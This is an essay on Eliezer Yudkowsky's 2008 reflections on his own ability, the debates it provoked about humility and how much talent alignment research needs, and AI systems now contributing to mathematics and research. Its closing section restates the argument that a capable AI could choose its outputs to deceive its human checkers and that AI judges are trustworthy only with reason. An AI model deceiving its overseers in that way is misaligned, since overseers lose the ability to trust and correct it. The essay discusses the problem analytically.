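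Other commenters questioned how much Yudkowsky had changed in 2002. One asked whether he had reconsidered working on AI at all, and quoted a message from December 2002 in which he said he would like to see organisations pursue human intelligence enhancement, given at least a hundred million dollars a year. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, thought the new stance was less unusual than Yudkowsky made out, because trying to understand AGI before building it was "theoretical AI research", which plenty of academics already did. A reader called Cormac found it odd that someone so open about his failures still wrote as though he had never admitted one, and asked how much those failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. The question is fair because Yudkowsky judges humility by what it changes, and he still sounded as certain as ever after changing his plans.

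### The brick wall at 40

Yudkowsky feared that he would run out of time. In the essay, he considers the possibility that he had wasted his youth. In that case, he writes, "I'll hit a brick wall at 40," and he could then only pass on his resources to someone still young enough to learn. He had just turned 29 when he wrote it, based on the 11 September 1979 date of birth given by the EA Forum, a discussion site.

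Commenters asked where the figure of 40 came from. One pointed out that Conway had turned 40 before Herreshoff was born, so he was well past the supposed limit when he impressed Herreshoff so much. Yudkowsky replied that he was relying partly on his father, who had changed at 40, and partly on other sources. Another reader said that plenty of people had done great work after that age. Jaynes was a good example, since he was still drafting the paradoxes chapter more than forty years after his doctorate.

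Yudkowsky's statements since he turned 40 in 2019 are gloomy, but they don't describe the kind of barrier to learning he feared. In the *Full Transcript* of his February 2023 appearance on the Bankless podcast, he said he was on "something of a sabbatical" after twenty years of work. He had come to believe that everyone was going to die, and he felt burned out. He might return to technical research at a small AI safety organisation, or he might just write. He was older, in poorer health and perhaps no longer working as hard as he used to. He said he had some idea of what he would do with a 25-year-old body and $10 billion. He complained of a lack of stamina, time and money, but did not say that he could no longer learn mathematics.

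Yudkowsky did not reach Jaynes's level in reflectivity either. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, a later post about how a mind's goals stay stable, still treats the research he led on decision theory and self-modifying agents as relevant, but refers to its "failure" and says the basic problem remains. He led most of that work in his thirties, so if it failed, reaching 40 was not the reason. The difficulty of the problem is a more likely explanation.

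### Whether self-doubt deserves pride

In *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), the LessWrong member Multifoliaterose objected to an earlier Yudkowsky post that told readers to take no pride in confessing their biases. Multifoliaterose argued that people do what makes them feel good and fit new facts into whatever story flatters them most, so they find bad news about themselves easier to accept if they can be proud of accepting it. Without that reward, they will find ways to avoid the news.

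The post then turned to Yudkowsky himself. A commenter had read him as believing that he was the most important person in human history, and he had not denied it when asked. Most of Multifoliaterose's acquaintances outside LessWrong who had heard of Yudkowsky thought he had delusions of grandeur. The journalist John Horgan was kinder in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, where he found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in Yudkowsky's writings but called it part of his charm.

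Airedale, a donor to the Singularity Institute and a former visiting fellow there, pointed out that in *The Level Above Mine* Yudkowsky had recognised greater ability than his own. Multifoliaterose found this reassuring and edited the post to say so, but still wanted an explicit denial. When Yudkowsky did write one, he said "I also disclaim that I do not believe myself to be the protagonist", and readers noted that, taken literally, this could mean the opposite of what he intended.

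In reply, Nesov separated claims about the world from claims about the person. If the world is in danger, Friendly AI is possible and would save it, and most people's work does nothing to help, then anyone who contributes even a little to Friendly AI is doing more important work than most people. Only the contribution is a fact about that person, and it can be small, so someone could be quite modest about their talent and still reach this conclusion. Nesov thought that Yudkowsky did overrate his ability to contribute technically, though less than the post suggested. Multifoliaterose agreed with nearly all of this and allowed that such researchers might credibly rank their work above that of 99.99% of people, but did not extend this to the claim to be the most valuable person who had ever lived.

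Another commenter pointed out that Friendly AI would draw on results people had worked out for other reasons, which means far more people might be contributing to it than Nesov assumed.

Yudkowsky argued against the principle that nobody can reasonably believe themselves the most important person in history before they have visibly changed its course. Suppose, he said, that a problem in decision theory is critical to Friendly AI and almost nobody is working on it. Anyone working on it who knew this would have to think their work enormously important. Under the principle, that belief is unreasonable, so nobody could know the problem to be critical, and we would have learned something about AI merely by disapproving of someone's self-image. He said he preferred to think about the problem rather than how important it made him.

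This works against an absolute rule, but not against the milder version that a commenter called khafra proposed, in which such a belief counts as evidence against the believer because most people who have held it were wrong. Strong enough evidence about AI can outweigh that.

Yudkowsky and Multifoliaterose were closer on pride than either noticed. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky gives himself credit for self-doubt if he has put effort into it. They disagreed only about whether admitting a flaw earns any credit by itself. Multifoliaterose is probably right that people need some encouragement to face bad news, but if admitting a flaw feels good enough, they may never get round to fixing it.

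In a note added to the post in 2014, Multifoliaterose wrote that the post had carried "unnecessary negative connotations" and that its criticisms no longer applied to MIRI, which had changed a great deal since 2010. Multifoliaterose did not withdraw the argument for taking pride in self-doubt in the note.

### Reverence for intelligence

In 2020, twelve years after Yudkowsky posted the essay, Carla Zoe Cremer cited it in a criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Cremer, who had five years' experience of the movement, wrote in a footnote that Yudkowsky "mentions his intelligence often", with the essay as her example. She was more concerned with the admiration around him and other leading figures than with Yudkowsky himself.

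Cremer argued that the movement was losing the feedback it needed to notice its mistakes. Its members preferred to hire and fund people who shared their values, so they increasingly thought alike. They also deferred to leaders whom they considered exceptionally intelligent. Anyone puzzled by a leader's decision had to wonder whether the decision was wrong or they had failed to understand it, and admitting their confusion risked making them look slow. Members could dismiss outside critics as less rational. They welcomed small disagreements, but deep ones that might expose a shared mistake seldom got a proper hearing. Cremer acknowledged that the data were sparse and that she was relying on her own impressions.

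In reply, one commenter agreed that the movement paid too much attention to intelligence compared with achievement, but said that people in machine learning and philosophy also hold their pioneers in awe, and that the articles praising Yudkowsky were "definitely jest". Cremer answered that she thought the habit harmful in a movement that meant to act on behalf of all humanity, though she had never thought it abnormal. Another commenter reported that people who worked directly on the problems were more sceptical than those further out. One practical suggestion was that members give a respected person's reason for a belief, rather than just saying that the person holds it, so that others can dispute the reason.

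The essay is awkward evidence for Cremer's argument, because Yudkowsky reports that two acquaintances each placed someone above him. Still, he accepts throughout that people are at different levels and that it matters a great deal who is at which level. A community can pick up that idea as easily from a humble essay as from a boastful one, and if its members also believe that they can't judge those above them, they have a ready excuse not to argue. Yudkowsky's own test for humility offers some protection, because it is based on what people changed after hearing a criticism, whoever it came from.

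## How much ability alignment research needs

Yudkowsky refuses to say that he can do important work without being as brilliant as Jaynes or Conway. His only reason is that "that's not how it works", and he doesn't explain how it does work. Some readers objected that people can do important work without being that brilliant.

Yudkowsky's replies and the follow-up posts suggest the following argument. The difficulty of building a safe self-improving AI doesn't depend on who is available to build it. Some problems have an ability threshold, below which no amount of work is enough. Yudkowsky expected his next problems to need more mathematics than he had used so far. If they need more than he can ever learn, either somebody more talented will solve them or nobody will.

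In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky recalls a volunteer who was eager to start on Friendly AI but "didn't have a hope". The man told him that if somebody with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky wouldn't have much luck finding help. Yudkowsky thinks even the best person available may not be good enough. He writes that somebody had to be the best physicist in ancient Greece, and asks whether that person could have visualised Newton.

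The Greek physicist is a poor example of someone limited by talent. One commenter on the essay pointed out that Archimedes may have been the greatest mathematician in history, yet he would fail a high-school calculus exam. He lacked the work of later mathematicians. Another reader told Yudkowsky not to despair of surpassing Jaynes, whose work had given him a head start that Jaynes never had, and added that you can now teach Darwin's idea to an eight-year-old. Better concepts reduce the ability needed to solve a given problem. Someone who lacks the ability to solve a problem can therefore still do useful work by finding concepts that make it easier for the next person.

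### Effort and the ante

A reader called Kragen noticed that the sentence Yudkowsky refused sounds a lot like "You and Your Research", a 1986 talk by the Bell Labs mathematician Richard Hamming. Hamming said that great work depends heavily on courage, drive and picking important problems. He also repeated a colleague's estimate that if two people have about the same ability, the one who works ten per cent harder will produce more than twice as much.

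Yudkowsky replied that it is "easy to talk about the importance of effort if you happen to be Hamming." He compared ability to the ante in poker, the stake a player puts in to join a hand. Players who can afford the ante are free to say that it matters little compared with skilful play. This is a fair answer to the ten-per-cent estimate, which assumes equal ability to begin with, but it is less convincing against another of Hamming's stories. Bill Pfann, who invented zone melting, a method of purifying semiconductors, came to Hamming with a vague idea and some equations. Hamming could see that Pfann didn't know much mathematics, and showed him how to run the computers, which made up for what he lacked. Pfann went on to collect the prizes in his field.

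Other readers made the case for ordinary scientists. One wrote that humanity would never have got anywhere if only people as clever as Jaynes made progress, since most of science advances in small steps. Another pointed out that anybody can help someone smarter by taking over their easiest tasks, as a brilliant scientist's secretary does. Commenting on *Above-Average AI Scientists*, a reader named James argued that fifty people just able to earn a master's in chemistry are worth far more than one person with Yudkowsky's IQ. A critic asked in reply whether it would be surprising if the best mathematicians or programmers were fifty times as productive as the weakest. The critic also saw a big difference between adding 200 passable assistants to four geniuses and relying on passable people alone.

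How much ability alignment research needs depends on whether ability limits what a person can solve or only how fast they can solve it. One commenter on the essay guessed that a 1-in-10,000 person reaches a given level of skill about three times as fast as a 1-in-1,000 person. If so, the slower person eventually reaches the same level, and ability sets a threshold only when there is a deadline. Suppose a problem would take the faster person 15 years and the slower one 45, and dangerous AI is 20 years away. The slower person will fail unless three such people can divide the work. Yudkowsky's argument depends on both a deadline and a problem that is hard to divide, and he defends neither assumption in the essay.

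The most useful comment in the thread was that uncertainty about Yudkowsky's ability "is dwarfed by uncertainty about the difficulty of the problem." Suppose he estimates his ability at 3.5 standard deviations above average, give or take 0.5, and the ability the problem needs at 4, give or take 2. His chance of being able enough is then about 40%. Learning that his ability is 4 would raise that chance only to 50%, and learning that it is 3 would lower it to 31%. Learning that the problem needs an ability of 2 would make him almost certain to be able enough, and learning that it needs 6 would leave him with almost no chance. With numbers like these, he would learn more by studying the problem than by asking his friends whether they know anyone more intelligent.

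### Whether talent still matters at the top

Robin Hanson, the economist who shared the blog with Yudkowsky, told him that his faith in mathematics was misplaced. Hanson said that mathematical talent isn't closely correlated with intellectual accomplishment, and that honing it takes time away from thinking about other things. Another reader cited studies, quoted by the sceptic Michael Shermer, that found no relation between creativity and intelligence at high levels of intelligence. Yudkowsky answered "I defy the data" and offered the mathematician John von Neumann as a counterexample. He was willing to believe that IQ tests stop working above 140, and mentioned that the physicist Richard Feynman had scored only 137. Other commenters corrected this to 123. Two biographies put the score in the 120s, and in one of them Feynman's sister remembers sneaking into the records as a child.

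Better evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that gave 12-year-olds a university entrance exam and followed them into adulthood. A commenter cited a 2006 report from the project, in which children at the 99.99th percentile in mathematics (1 in 10,000) later achieved significantly more than those at the 99.8th (1 in 500). The two levels are about 0.8 standard deviations apart, though most teachers would call both groups brilliant. An earlier paper from the project, *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski and colleagues, 2001), followed 320 children with exceptional mathematical or verbal ability, who pursued doctorates at more than fifty times the usual rate.

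The study counts against the idea that extra talent stops mattering above some fairly modest level. It gives less support to the idea of a minimum ability below which people can't succeed. The 1-in-500 children achieved less on average but still achieved things, as you would expect if ability mainly affects speed or the odds of success. The researchers also counted achievements of every kind, so people could choose problems that suited them, whereas Yudkowsky had one particular problem to solve. The study also can't separate talent from what tends to come with it, such as early encouragement and a liking for the subject.

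### Mathematics or philosophy

Yudkowsky told Hanson that he had "a specific sense" that his next problems would need more mathematics, rather than a general faith in it. He meant the kind Jaynes used, not the kind Andrew Wiles used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Years later Wei Dai, a cryptographer and a regular on LessWrong, asked whether he still thought so. The main problems looked philosophical to Dai, who thought that researchers were seldom stuck on a calculation and mostly had no idea how to approach the question. He thought that progress needed rationality, motivation, background knowledge, mathematical talent and good philosophical intuition, and that the last was perhaps the rarest because nobody knows how to teach it or screen for it. If so, Herreshoff's opinion that Yudkowsky was far ahead of Conway in this respect matters more than the comparison that had upset Yudkowsky.

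Dai still doubted that Yudkowsky could do the job alone. Cryptographers have often adopted a mathematical definition of "secure" and found out years later that it was wrong, even with hundreds of people attacking one another's ideas, and a definition of "friendly" ought to be harder to get right. Yudkowsky agreed that no one person should formalise Friendliness, and wanted at least one first-rate cryptographer on the team, but he didn't count that work as philosophy. He expected some of the philosophical problems to look obvious once solved. He thought two would be unusually hard to check: how to tell moral progress from moral error, and how to certify that a computation is not a conscious person, so that an AI can run it without wronging anyone. He hoped to split these two off and publish most of the answers for others to examine.

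Dai doubted that the work would divide so neatly. In cryptography, the same people usually invent a concept, define it and do the proofs, because what they can prove affects which concepts are worth having. If Dai is right, alignment research needs several rare abilities in one person, or in a few people who work closely together, and the threshold of ability is higher than Yudkowsky's talk of mathematics suggests.

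### Who chooses to work on it

Yudkowsky also had a theory about why the field wasn't attracting people with the necessary ability. At lunch during an early AGI conference, he learned that the head of a funded AGI project at a major corporation, a man with better credentials than his own, was a creationist. Yudkowsky concluded that "there was no test you needed to pass" to start such a project. The other attendees struck him as above-average scientists, abler than those at an ordinary AI conference but well below the leading researchers in the field.

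Yudkowsky attributed this to selection. In the 1950s someone like John McCarthy would take on general intelligence because nobody knew how hard it was, and McCarthy later realised, with regret, that he couldn't do it. By 2008 someone like Peter Norvig knew what he could and couldn't do, and made his career in mainstream AI instead. That left AGI to people who didn't understand how hard it was. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is mostly Yudkowsky's impression of people at conferences. Yudkowsky himself is also an obvious exception, since he thought the problem was terribly hard and stayed because he thought the stakes were enormous.

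The picture is out of date as a description of today's laboratories. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the danger, points out that the leading AI companies now openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can. They have the money and prestige to hire almost anyone, and Levent Alpöge, who released the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, works at Anthropic. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, warning that a breakthrough might repopulate the field with "Norvig-class minds" and that a mob of ordinary researchers could build an AI by sharing their partial successes, with little control over the result. James also did well in predicting that AGI would grow out of continuous improvements to commercial services, with no precise theory behind it.

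Yudkowsky has since applied the selection argument to AI safety. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of 43 reasons to expect disaster, he writes that nearly everyone in the field picks problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. Some surely do, as in any science. But this accusation is hard to refute, because he can take any success as proof that the problem was easy.

### Hiring a genius

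The young Conway of the essay had not appeared by 2022, and people in Yudkowsky's circle were discussing whether to hire a mathematician of that ability. The usual candidate was Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA. One proposal was to offer mathematicians and programmers of his rank $5 million each for a year's work on AI safety. A LessWrong member drafted an email to Tao and asked for comments. Readers told him that it was pushy and relied on famous names instead of arguments, and that Tao would probably dismiss it as crank mail.

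Yudkowsky said that if Tao turned up wanting to work on the problem, MIRI would "absolutely pay him". But Yudkowsky's advisers had always told him that money won't get people of that calibre to work on something that doesn't interest them, and MIRI had found the same with ordinary professors. A mathematician in the discussion partly disagreed, pointing out that Abhinav Kumar, who helped to solve the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, had left MIT for a hedge fund, and that the Chinese company Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists.

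In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky doubts that paying proven geniuses to work on alignment would succeed, even if they came. They mostly come from fields where people can quickly tell whether a result is good, which is how their genius was recognised, and they may do much less well without that feedback. They also chose fields where their talent would show, not necessarily those where humanity most needed it. He thinks neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. He concedes that real talents have a better chance than "a random bloke off the street", especially if they are still in their 20s, interested and well read. He would still put more hope in promising large rewards for good work, to be paid after it is done.

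A commenter under *terry tao is hosting an ai to assist mathematical reasoning* questioned why it had to be Tao. They heard the idea of recruiting him several times a year, but had never heard a reason beyond his being "famous for being very smart". Someone at MIRI had raised the more practical difficulty that AI safety had no well-posed mathematical questions to give him.

Scott Aaronson's case hints at what might have happened. Aaronson, a leading theorist of quantum computing, had said he might be willing to spend a year on alignment, and in June 2022 he announced that he was going to OpenAI to do so. His best-known work there was a method for watermarking text written by a language model. It is a clever solution to a well-defined problem, but that problem is quite far from the one that worried Yudkowsky. A single case proves little, though the person at MIRI might have predicted this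 result.

Yudkowsky's test for a core researcher is whether they could have written *AGI Ruin* from scratch, unprompted. A graduate student moving from mathematics into alignment called this view "insane", arguing that nobody expects climate researchers to have discovered climate change for themselves. Yudkowsky's own history also raises doubts about the test, because he spent six years on AI before he saw that his designs would have killed everyone.

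Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, published a longer reply in June 2022. He thought other researchers hadn't written such a list because they had better things to do. He said his centre's report on Eliciting Latent Knowledge describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, about half of which Yudkowsky's list leaves out. He also thought Yudkowsky gave too little weight to trial and error, because researchers can learn from many failures that kill nobody before they reach the one that matters, and AI systems may help them learn.

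Researchers need less insight when they can experiment, because they can find their mistakes by testing. MIRI argues, however, that many of the problems with superintelligence don't show up in weaker systems, so researchers must solve them on the "first critical try". If that is right, someone has to foresee those problems by thought alone, which takes the sort of ability Yudkowsky was looking for.

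### Making people cleverer

In 2008, a reader asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't trying to improve human intelligence instead of working on AI. Another reader replied that AI was the more effective way to bring more intelligence into the world. Yudkowsky now holds something close to the opposite view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence. They see enhancing human intelligence as one of the more hopeful ways to use the time, because the enhanced people might be clever enough to solve alignment and, just as importantly, to notice when they haven't solved it.

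The best-understood method, embryo selection, is slow and fairly weak. Suppose that a genetic test explains 10% of the variation in intelligence, and that parents choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and siblings differ in only about half of the genetic variance, so the expected gain is

$$1.54\times\sqrt{0.10/2}\approx 0.34$$

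standard deviations, or about 5 IQ points. That sounds like little, but it would roughly quadruple the share of those children who end up more than four standard deviations above average. They would also be in nursery school when the first of the decisions that worry Yudkowsky came up. Better tests or treatments for adults would change the sum, but nobody has shown that any treatment can turn an able adult into a Conway. The proposal therefore depends on the halt, and the halt would have to last for decades. Nothing would oblige the enhanced children to work on safety, either.

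### When machines supply the talent

Meanwhile, the shortage of mathematical talent that worried Yudkowsky in 2008 has eased in a way that hardly anyone in the thread imagined. The number theorist Jared Lichtman spent years on a problem about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, which Paul Erdős and two colleagues had posed in 1966, and he consulted many experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved it. Lichtman was surprised that the proof didn't start by moving from analysis to probability, as everyone had done since a 1935 paper by Erdős. The model therefore contributed an approach that specialists had missed, as well as speed.

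AI systems also show some of the judgement that research needs. In "TasteVal" (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. They found that the model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. By their measure, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

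An optimist can say that the minimum ability alignment research requires of humans is disappearing. A researcher with good questions and modest mathematics is now in Pfann's position, with a far better machine. Christiano's hope that AI would help with alignment research looks more reasonable than it did in 2022. If AI systems keep getting better at choosing experiments this quickly, it may soon matter little whether any human is as able as Conway.

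Yudkowsky would reply that the threshold of ability now applies to the person who accepts the answer. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that humans can't check any AI output powerful enough to save the world, because an AI whose plans we fully understand is weaker than we are in that domain. A capable AI could also choose its outputs to deceive us. Using a second AI as the judge only helps if we have some reason to trust it. Dai's point about cryptography adds to the difficulty, because if concepts and proofs have to develop together, a human can't first settle what "friendly" means and then leave the mathematics to a machine.

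Yudkowsky's position is too strong as a claim about all alignment research. Much of that research consists of repeatable experiments on existing models, and AI help should lower the ability a human needs to do it. His position is more persuasive about the final step, when someone must decide whether a system more capable than its makers is safe to run. Jaffe and Sherburn could compare the model's choices with those of human experts by how efficiently each used computing power, and Pfann could check his computed answers by purifying some germanium. Nobody has yet found a comparable check for the goals of a superintelligence. Finding one is itself a research problem, and it may require a very able person, a very able machine, or only a good idea.
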